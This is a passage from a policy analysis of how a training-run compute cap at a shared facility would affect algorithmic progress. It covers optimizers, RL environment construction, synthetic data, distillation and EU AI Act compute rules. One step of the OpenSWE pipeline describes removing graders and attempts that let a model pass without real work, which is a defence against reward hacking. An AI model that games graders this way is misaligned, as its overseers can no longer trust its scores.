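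They also found that gains overlap. The changes they tested would have improved efficiency by a factor of 21.7 if each had kept its full effect, but the combined improvement was only a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the gains in a facility's published papers would therefore greatly overestimate its contribution.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort innovations into "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent" ones. They trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style model for 50,000 steps with different methods. For each method, they divided the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss by the number the new method needed. A result below 1 means the new method made training less efficient.

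| Method | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Mark each token's position in the text | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Combines three improvements | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares keys between attention heads | 0.67 | 0.93 |
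| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some of the others | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three rows as compute-independent and the last two as compute-dependent. The distinction is useful, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The combined gain in the third row fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it does not look independent of compute. The last two methods improved with size but never beat the baseline.

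The larger model's results also seem to contain an error. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 within the 50,000 steps, while the baseline only reached 3.54. By the paper's definition, sparse attention's gain should be above 1, not 0.96. The classification relies more on case studies of well-known innovations, such as the Transformer, than on these runs.

A method can look mediocre or even harmful in small models and still be valuable in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. A researcher who sees a gain of 0.52 will normally drop the idea, so a run-size limit could prevent some discoveries even though it permits the experiments. However, a limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves a lot of room to notice such a method, since the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM was already visible below 10^17 FLOP.

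### How much a developer could learn below the limit

At $2.2 million per 10^24 FLOP, Kimi K2's pre-training would have cost about $6.7 million. If Muon needs only 52% as much compute as AdamW, it saved Moonshot about $6.2 million. If the speed-up was 1.1 times, it saved less than $700,000. To find out which is closer, Moonshot would have had to train K2 again with AdamW, at a cost of at least another $6.7 million. The K2 report instead relies on the earlier Moonlight experiments as evidence of Muon's advantage. Since Moonshot went ahead without making this comparison, the limit would not have deprived it of the result.

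Moonshot needed to know that Muon would train a large model without failing and that it was probably no worse than AdamW. Experiments below 10^24 FLOP were enough to establish both for a run three times the limit, but they would be weaker evidence for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Muon needed new corrections to train Moonlight and more to train K2, and another fault could appear between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. A developer would have to find it during the large run, which could mean restarting from a saved copy and losing days of work. That makes the first large run after a cap ends riskier and more expensive, but it doesn't erase the savings from a better optimizer.

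The shared facility would matter most for the middle stage of Muon's development, when Moonshot used runs of about Moonlight's size to learn whether the optimizer was worth using in a flagship model. The speedrun needs only eight chips, so it could be done without the facility. Moonlight would take about six months on the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, but seven hours at the facility.

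Most of these tests would also help people who train models under the cap, so an operator couldn't infer much from them about a member's plans. But if a member keeps working on a method that performs worse than the standard one at every permitted size, the operator has good reason to ask what size of model the method is for.

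## Building reinforcement-learning environments

Muon reduces the compute needed for pre-training. Progress in the reinforcement learning that follows also depends on the environments in which the model practises. An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files or programs those actions affect. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. Training rewards the model's successful attempts.

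Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. They give a copy of Airbnb as an example of an environment. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments often hold only one task, because setting up another code project takes little work.

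### From a bug report to a training task

Fu, Wu and colleagues (*daVinci-Env*, 2026) built OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 coding environments, starting from about 572,000 code changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

1. Write the tasks. Each change had to come with a description of the problem it was meant to solve, which became the instruction.
2. Provide the tools. An AI agent read the project's documentation and built a container, a sealed-off copy of the project with all the software it needs to run.
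3. Build the grader. Another agent wrote a script that runs the relevant tests. The tests had to fail on the original code and pass once the programmer's fix was in place.
4. Check the difficulty. An existing model, GLM-4.7, attempted each task four times. The researchers kept successful attempts at tasks that it solved once or twice.
5. Close ways of gaming the score. An agent looked for graders that awarded a pass without running a real test. The researchers also removed attempts that used a command for downloading newer code, which could contain the answer.
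6. Train. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on about 13,000 successful attempts from roughly 9,000 environments.

Fu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning in the last step, but developers can use the same environments for reinforcement learning. The difficulty check then matters even more, because common algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

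advantage = score − average score of all attempts at the task

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Checking whether a model can ever solve a difficult task takes many attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 73% in 64 and 92% in 128. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

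### How little of this counts as training

Suppose a team writes 1,000 tasks and has a model with 32 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K2, attempt each one 16 times. If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, the model writes 3.2 × 10^8 tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is

2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^8) ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

The check's compute is about 1/49,000 of a 10^24 FLOP limit, which doesn't apply to inference. At 5% utilisation, the check would take about 114 H100-hours and cost $230. The hypothetical facility could finish it in 41 seconds.

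Newer tasks take longer. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) puts the average attempt at a frontier task at around 100,000 tokens. With 64 attempts of that length, the check would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP and cost about $4,600. The real cost would be a few times higher, because the rule of thumb leaves out the compute for comparing each new token with all the earlier ones.

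The remaining construction work mostly takes people, ordinary computers and more inference. The limit on training-run size would apply only when someone trained a model on the tasks. Fine-tuning OpenSWE's larger, 72-billion-parameter model took at most about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual rule for estimating training compute, or 0.4% of the limit.

### INTELLECT-3 and the Environments Hub

Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs a public library of environments called the Environments Hub. The company gathered more than 400 environments and tests in two months of 2025 by paying outside contributors, according to its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025).

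*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used environments from the Hub to train a model. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai had already pre-trained. GLM-4.5-Air uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token.

| Subject | Tasks | Grader | Attempts per task to check difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | Compares the answer with the known one, and a second model rechecks answers marked wrong | 8 |
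| Code | 8,600 | Runs up to 15 tests | 8 |
| Science | 29,300 | Compares answers, with help from a second model | 16 |
| Logic puzzles | 11,600 | Checks the solution with a program | 16 |
| Web research | 2,200 | Gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise | Not given |
| Software engineering | Not given | Runs the project's own tests | Not given |

The difficulty checks in the table add up to about 893,000 attempts, all by models with 4 billion parameters. If each attempt took 10,000 tokens, the checks used about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit.

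Training took much more. Prime Intellect used 512 Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory, for two months. At 40% utilisation, they could have performed just over 10^24 FLOP. But the two months included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and trial versions of both. During reinforcement learning, 44 of the 60 machines in use generated attempts and 16 updated the weights. Even if those 16 had trained for the full two months at the same utilisation, they would have performed about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the limit. So the limit would have allowed the reinforcement-learning run, and an inspector who counted only weight updates would have missed most of the chips' work.

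INTELLECT-3 scored higher than Z.ai's own finished version of GLM-4.5-Air on all six benchmarks that Senghaas and colleagues reported. Its score rose from 82.0% to 88.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 61.5% to 69.3% on a coding test, but only from 73.3% to 74.4% on a set of difficult science questions. These gains can't all be credited to the environments, because Prime Intellect had fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on a very large collection of worked answers, many of them written by DeepSeek-R1, and it didn't test how the model would have done without the environments.

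### What developers buy and what they pay

Frontier developers build some environments themselves and buy others from specialised startups and data companies. Barber and Denain report these prices:

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| A supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

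The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is large for a new market but small next to the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2026. Demand has also grown quickly. A product head at Scale AI, a large data company, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

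Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should pay more for each task. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480 of compute per task in a training run. Over five runs, that comes to $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on a task's design makes little sense if a bad task wastes the compute. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments. The $15 was the public price for using xAI's Grok 4, and a developer may pay much less to run its own model. The prices that Barber and Denain heard were mostly below the prediction. Still, if good tasks make expensive compute more productive, a facility that helps people build them also raises the value of frontier developers' own chips.

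Environments also spread easily. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American companies sell about $500 million worth of data, including environments, to Chinese developers. Some of these developers reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they can assume those products are good. Vendors can sell additional copies at almost no cost. Exclusive access to an environment costs four or five times as much. If a public facility released its environments, every frontier developer could get them for free.

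### Does a larger collection help?

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of whether the number of environments matters. They trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. All four did better with more environments. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, such as lists of numbers to sort, so the improvement came from variety rather than a larger supply of problems.

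They then used 400 environments to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training data. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points after about 1,100 H100-hours, which would cost $2,200 at $2 an hour. Another 3,600 H100-hours on the old data had added only 0.49 points. That comparison favors the environments, because any new training data might have helped this model. In a separate test with a different model, training on the environments beat training on a high-quality set of 103,000 mathematics problems by about 2 points.

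Other results are less encouraging. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that three small models improved when the number of environments rose from 50 to 75, and improved less when it rose again to 85. The second increase added only 10 environments, so this is weak evidence of diminishing returns. *LegoEnv* (2026) is more worrying. Reinforcement learning on 1,516 environments raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on unfamiliar tasks from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The model's scores on its training tasks kept rising after its performance on other tasks had stopped improving.

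The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference. In *EnvHarness* (2026), environments aimed at a model's current weaknesses helped more than the same number of untargeted ones, though the model learned by collecting written skills, without changes to its weights. Poorly chosen tasks can also do harm. After supervised training on tasks that always required an action, two weaker models in *LegoEnv* became worse at recognising requests they should decline.

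### Can the same set help a larger model?

OpenSWE offers some evidence. Fu and colleagues trained models of two sizes on it and used a standard test of fixing software bugs to compare them with models trained on SWE-rebench, an older set.

| Training environments | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

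The environments were useful at both sizes, but OpenSWE's lead over the older set shrank from 12.2 points with the smaller model to 2.6 with the larger. A developer who judged OpenSWE by the smaller model would have greatly overestimated its advantage for the larger one. Fu and colleagues say that larger models benefit more from additional data, but the larger model's lead over the smaller one grew only from 3.1 to 3.6 points during training in one set-up and stayed at 5.2 in the other.

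Coding practice also seemed to improve the models' mathematics. On one test, the smaller model gained 8 points and the larger gained 12. But Fu and colleagues compared the trained models with models that had no post-training, and the training examples came from another model, GLM-4.7. So some of the gain may come from learning to answer questions properly or from imitating GLM-4.7.

Small models can also make an environment look worse than it is. *EnvScaler* (2026) found that grading errors hurt small models more, and that the strategies they learn carry over less well to new environments. A poor result on a small model therefore doesn't rule out a benefit for a large one. None of these comparisons is near frontier scale.

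Even a good environment becomes less useful as models improve. Barber and Denain's interviewees might discard a task once a model succeeds in about 70% of its attempts. ChinaTalk says that the resulting fall in value encourages vendors to sell environments to as many customers as possible while they can. Zeng and colleagues keep environments useful for longer by making problems harder whenever a model gets at least 90% right at the current level.

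Under a run-size limit, environments would probably stay useful for longer because models would improve more slowly. But tasks written over ten years to suit models trained with 10^24 FLOP might be too easy for a much larger model trained after the limit ended. The simulated programs and graders would outlast those tasks, since developers could reuse them with harder ones.

### Labour, automation and the facility's chips

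When people write the tasks, compute is a tiny part of the cost. A thousand tasks cost between $200,000 and $2 million at market prices, while the difficulty check in the worked example costs $230. Barber and Denain heard that the main bottleneck was keeping quality high as production grows, which requires managers who can supervise contractors and check their work. More chips don't solve that problem. Sixteen H100s, which would be unmonitored under MIRI's draft, could finish that difficulty check in seven hours.

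Automated construction replaces much of this labour with compute. OpenSWE cost $891,000 to build and another $576,000 for the attempts and selection, a total of about $1.47 million, or $163 for each environment the researchers kept. Fu and colleagues say computing and infrastructure costs are high enough to exclude most academic groups. The whole sum would buy 735,000 chip-hours on H100s at $2 an hour. Sixteen chips would take more than five years to provide that much compute, while the facility could provide it in about three days.

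In a year, the facility could run 119 projects of this size, yielding about a million selected environments. At market prices, a million tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion, compared with $175 million for the chips. This comparison overstates the facility's contribution, because the projects would need around 68 million suitable code changes, and another bug from a public code library is probably worth less to a developer than a realistic copy of business software. Zeng and colleagues also tried having frontier models build environments, but found the quality hard to maintain and wrote all 400 by hand. The facility's contribution therefore depends mainly on how far agents can replace the people who design and check tasks.

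An operator would find it difficult to refuse this work without also refusing safety research. Prime Intellect describes training environments and tests of AI agents as "basically the same thing", since both combine tasks, software to attempt them and scoring rules. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, a safety institute needs tasks, tools and a grader, and it has to run the model many times to get a reliable result. This test would look the same in the facility's logs as a developer's difficulty check. The operator could ask members to keep test environments private, but a developer can train on any environment it obtains.

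## Synthetic data and distillation

Fu and colleagues trained their coding models on successful attempts that another model, GLM-4.7, had made in the OpenSWE environments. Those attempts were synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has written or rewritten. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is distillation. Writing the data is inference, so a limit on training-run size covers only the training that follows.

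### How developers make the data

1. Choose seed material, such as web pages, textbooks or maths problems.
2. Generate text. A model rewrites each document in a new style, perhaps as questions and answers, or writes something new, such as a worked solution.
3. Filter the results. Developers remove duplicates, garbled text and, where they can check, wrong answers.
4. Mix the remainder with natural text and train on the mixture.

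*BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the second step. A large model can write from its own knowledge, or a small model can rephrase existing documents. Rephrasing covers more subjects with less compute.

If a model with 32 billion active parameters writes one trillion tokens, at the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the job takes

2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Generating the dataset is not a training run. At 5% utilisation, it would take about 356,000 H100-hours and cost $710,000. The hypothetical facility could finish in a day and a half, while the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would need two and a half years. Developers could then use the dataset in any number of training runs, whether of 10^23 or 10^27 FLOP.

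Rewriting takes about twice as much compute per token, because the model also has to read the original. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, write the total cost of a model and its rewritten data as

C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

N and D describe the new model, as in the earlier formulas. N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R is the rewritten share of the tokens. A 32-billion-parameter rewriter would use 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, and a 3-billion-parameter one would use 1.2 × 10^22. The smaller one may be good enough, since Roberts and colleagues report that the *BeyondWeb* experiments showed little further benefit from rewriters with more than about 3 billion parameters.

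### DeepSeek-R1's worked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a much smaller dataset. DeepSeek gave a partly trained version of R1 a large set of questions, mostly in maths and code, collected several answers to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. This produced about 600,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens.

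Making the dataset took 5,000 hours on H800 chips and cost $10,000. At 5% utilisation, those hours amount to about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP limit.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on the examples, going through them two or three times. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. For comparison, DeepSeek trained the same base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without any examples from R1.

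| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited R1, which took about four times as much. It would also have prohibited pre-training the base models of the larger students. The 32-billion-parameter base model, for example, was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But those base models already exist, and anyone could still fine-tune them on R1's answers, because each fine-tuning run is far below the limit. DeepSeek has also released R1's weights, so even under a cap on new training runs, anyone with enough chips could use it to generate more training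 examples.

None of the students matched R1 on these tests. DeepSeek concluded that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. But it also used the 800,000 examples to train R1 itself, fine-tuning R1's base model on them before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

### Rewriting text for Kimi K2

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon partly because good text is scarce and Muon gets more out of each token. It also had a model rephrase some of the text in different styles and from different perspectives, because a model trained on a factual document once misses much of its content, and one trained on it many times may start to memorise the wording. The rephrasing model rewrote long documents one short excerpt at a time, with the surrounding text as context, and Moonshot joined the excerpts together. Moonshot then checked that each new version kept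 the original meaning.

*Kimi K2* describes a test in which Moonshot took an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, trained it further in three different ways, and asked each resulting model short factual questions. Ten passes over the original Wikipedia text gave 23.8% accuracy, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different rewritten versions gave 28.9%. If the rewrites were about as long as the originals, all three took about the same training compute. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite, and Moonshot ultimately rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

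The test doesn't show how much rewriting improved the finished model. Moonshot calls the early results promising but warns of factual errors and invented content. It also isn't sure how well the method works on other subjects or much larger datasets.

Other developers have since reported much larger synthetic datasets. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, unrelated to Kimi K2. It describes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including step-by-step reasoning for 250 million maths problems and 259 million programming tasks.

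The K2-Horizon team found that its main problem was variety, because a model asked for trillions of tokens soon repeats itself. It varied the prompts by combining independent attributes at random, which gave tens of billions of possible prompts for programming tasks alone. It then checked the text for variety by compressing it, since repetitive text shrinks more. The team skipped most checks for correctness, arguing that an error such as "2 + 2 = 5" is one bad token in a document whose other tokens are still useful.

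The largest K2-Horizon model has about 23.6 billion active parameters. Training it on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would take 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the limit would allow all of it. The team has published its pre-training data and the code that produced it, so a frontier developer can use either for free.

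### Synthetic and natural text at equal compute

A model trained on synthetic data may do well only because its developer spent extra compute writing the data. Roberts and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the compute used for rewriting as part of each model's budget. They trained models with between 3 × 10^18 and 9 × 10^19 FLOP on mixtures of web text and rewrites by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A scaling law fitted mainly to these runs predicted that the best share of rewrites would rise from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at 10^22 FLOP.

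The prediction was tested on four models with 22 billion parameters each. They were scored in bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of unfamiliar text, so lower is better. The model trained on 32% rewrites scored 0.983, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on natural text, and it also beat the models trained on 50% and 100% rewrites. Rewriting accounted for only about 1.6% of the 32% model's compute.

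The gain is less general than the averages suggest. A third of the average improvement across the 16 sources of test text came from one source, a collection of computer code. SmolLM2's training data included a lot of code, while the natural training text contained little. On Wikipedia and news text, the improvement was 0.01 or less. Rewrites also helped less when the researchers started from a different collection of web text. On maths and code tests, however, training on rewrites alone was far better than training on natural text alone.

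An earlier study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), trained about 600 models with up to 3 billion parameters. According to Roberts and colleagues, it found that a training mix with about 30% rephrased text worked best, and that rephrased text alone was worse than natural text. The study didn't count the compute used to generate the synthetic data.

### Does training on model output make models worse?

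In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues argued that models degrade if each generation learns from the output of the last. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later generations wrote increasingly repetitive nonsense.

When each model trains on text written by the previous one, rare content disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions an obscure fact, and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the fact. If none does, the next model can't learn the fact from that text, and neither can any model after it.

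Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on discarding the old data. When they added each generation's output to the original text, performance stayed stable. In their simplified mathematical model, error grows with every generation if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its starting value if the data accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues had already found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original text.

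Developers usually do something closer to the second experiment, keeping natural text in the mixture and basing many synthetic documents on real ones. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training data were up to 64% synthetic in the later phases. The collapse experiment therefore provides little evidence about a single, well-mixed round of synthetic data, and the controlled comparisons show that such a round can help.

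None of these comparisons tested many successive rounds of training on model output, so their results may not apply there. Models already write some of the text on the web, so developers can't easily tell how much human-written text they have. For this reason, Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023. If members of a facility spent ten years training models on the output of earlier ones, they would have good reason to keep an archive of older human writing.

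### Catching up with a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer obtain some of a stronger model's abilities without training an equally large one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the strongest case for its importance. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

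| Developer | Exchanges | What the developer sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, and grades for use in reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use and computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

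Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges can't establish that. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples in its own R1 dataset, though well-chosen exchanges could still matter. Anthropic doesn't measure how much the outputs improved anyone's model, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude.

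Followers can also distil openly released models. The Korean developers of Solar Open generated 4.5 trillion tokens with open models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes synthetic data generated by open models stronger than the developer's own.

A shared facility isn't essential for distillation when someone else runs the teacher. If each exchange with Claude produced 2,000 tokens and the model had 100 billion active parameters, the 16 million exchanges would have taken about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP on chips Anthropic paid for. A developer who already had a base model would need the facility only to fine-tune it, which used 0.25% of the limit in the R1 example. The facility would matter more if the developer wanted to generate trillions of tokens with a large open model.

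### Data for the next frontier model

A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so synthetic data can help it only if a model can learn from the output of a model no better than itself. DeepSeek's method suggests one way to do this. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, a program can discard the nine failures, and training on solutions selected this way can make the model succeed more often.

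Rewriting doesn't require a stronger teacher either. In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on only 5 billion tokens of natural text, taught it to follow instructions with just 1,000 examples from a stronger model, and had it rewrite all of the text. They then trained new models of the same size on mixtures of the originals and the rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best result from repeating the natural text.

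The compute budgets didn't include training the rewriter itself, which would have used a third as much compute as the smallest budget but only 4% as much as the largest. The largest budget was only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so this is still weak evidence about a frontier run. The 22-billion-parameter model from the first experiment provides a little more evidence. It predicted 10 of the 16 sources better than SmolLM2 did, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute, so the rewriter's ability didn't set a strict limit on the model's.

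*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that such gains can largely survive later training. A 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points higher with synthetic data than with repeated natural text, and still led by 3.7 points after fine-tuning. Frontier developers evidently see some value in the approach, since *BeyondWeb* notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in developing GPT-5.

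Larger runs also need more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 1.8 trillion tokens and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 18 trillion. A developer at the limit could often find enough good natural text, but one training at a hundred times the limit might have to repeat text or generate more. Trillions of good tokens from the facility could therefore be more useful to a later frontier run than to the models the facility's members are allowed to train. This difference would shrink if many developers kept training small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, as they do today.

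### What a count of training FLOP misses

Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. The usual count includes pre-training and post-training, but leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, generate its outputs, write synthetic data and train reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. European rules count such compute, according to Epoch AI, but a former US executive order didn't.

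A second problem is that some operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI achieved this by adding less than 10% to GPT-4o's compute, although it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Tools such as web search can also improve a finished model with no further training. Epoch AI still considers FLOP counts useful for deciding which models deserve closer attention, partly because auditors can check the counts after training.

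Counting the missing compute would create problems. If a student's total included its teacher's training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 would exceed a 10^24 limit, even though its own fine-tuning took about 10^20 FLOP. The hospitals' scan-reading model would exceed it too if R1 had written some of its training examples. If ten developers used the same trillion-token dataset, inspectors would have to decide whether to count all 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP toward each developer's total, or a tenth.

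Neither answer would help the facility's operator when a member asks to generate the data, because there may not yet be a training run to count the compute against. The chip logs wouldn't show what the text was for, but the prompts would reveal more. Anthropic recognised the campaigns against Claude partly by their huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities. An operator could look for the same pattern, but only if members let it read their prompts.

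## European rules on what counts as training compute

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to work out how much compute counts toward a model. The Act lets developers train models of any size and uses compute only to help determine their legal duties. To apply the law, officials had to distinguish a model's own training from the experiments, data generation and testing around it. An operator who wanted to look beyond the size of training runs would have to make the same distinction.

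### Two thresholds

The Act covers "general-purpose" models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models.

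The European Commission's AI Office first proposed a lower number, 10^22 FLOP, in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), based on the compute developers typically used to train models with a billion parameters. The Commission later dropped several example models below 10^23 FLOP because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

Whether a model is general-purpose depends on its range of tasks as well as its training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather is not general-purpose. The hospitals' scan-reading model would be exempt from these duties for the same reason, however much compute it used, but a run-size limit would apply to it just as it would to any chatbot.

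The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. The Commission presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most capable and could pose a "systemic risk" to the public. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it can learn this before training starts.

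### Models that never reach the market

The Act's definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The European Commission also considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and notes that smaller experimental runs may come earlier. Both provisions would exclude Meta's scaling-law experiments for Llama 3.1 405B, because the small models were never products and Meta trained them before the large model's life began.

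A developer can't avoid the law just by keeping a model in-house. The Commission treats a model as on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. It is unclear whether this covers a model used only to write training data for a commercial model.

People who modify someone else's model take on duties of their own only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A single job at a facility with a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run could not reach that.

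### What goes into the total

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 test, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. For the 10^25 test, they count "cumulative" compute, which should include all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, apart from listed exceptions.

The cumulative total includes:

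- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the weights
- generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including outputs the developer discards
- the earlier training of any weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point

Developers can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests
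- research that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method
- failed experiments in generating data, if the developer discards the results
- training the teacher used for distillation, or helper models such as reward models
- repeating calculations to save memory

If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten. If the developer rejects the whole batch and tries another approach, none of that batch's compute counts. A developer who tests ten ways of generating data and keeps one therefore counts only the compute for that one, including its rejected answers.

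### A worked example

Suppose a developer outside the cap builds a model with 100 billion parameters, using some training text written by an earlier model of the same size. All the quantities below are invented.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^21 | Yes |
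| Reinforcement learning: updating the weights on 500 billion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^23 | Yes |
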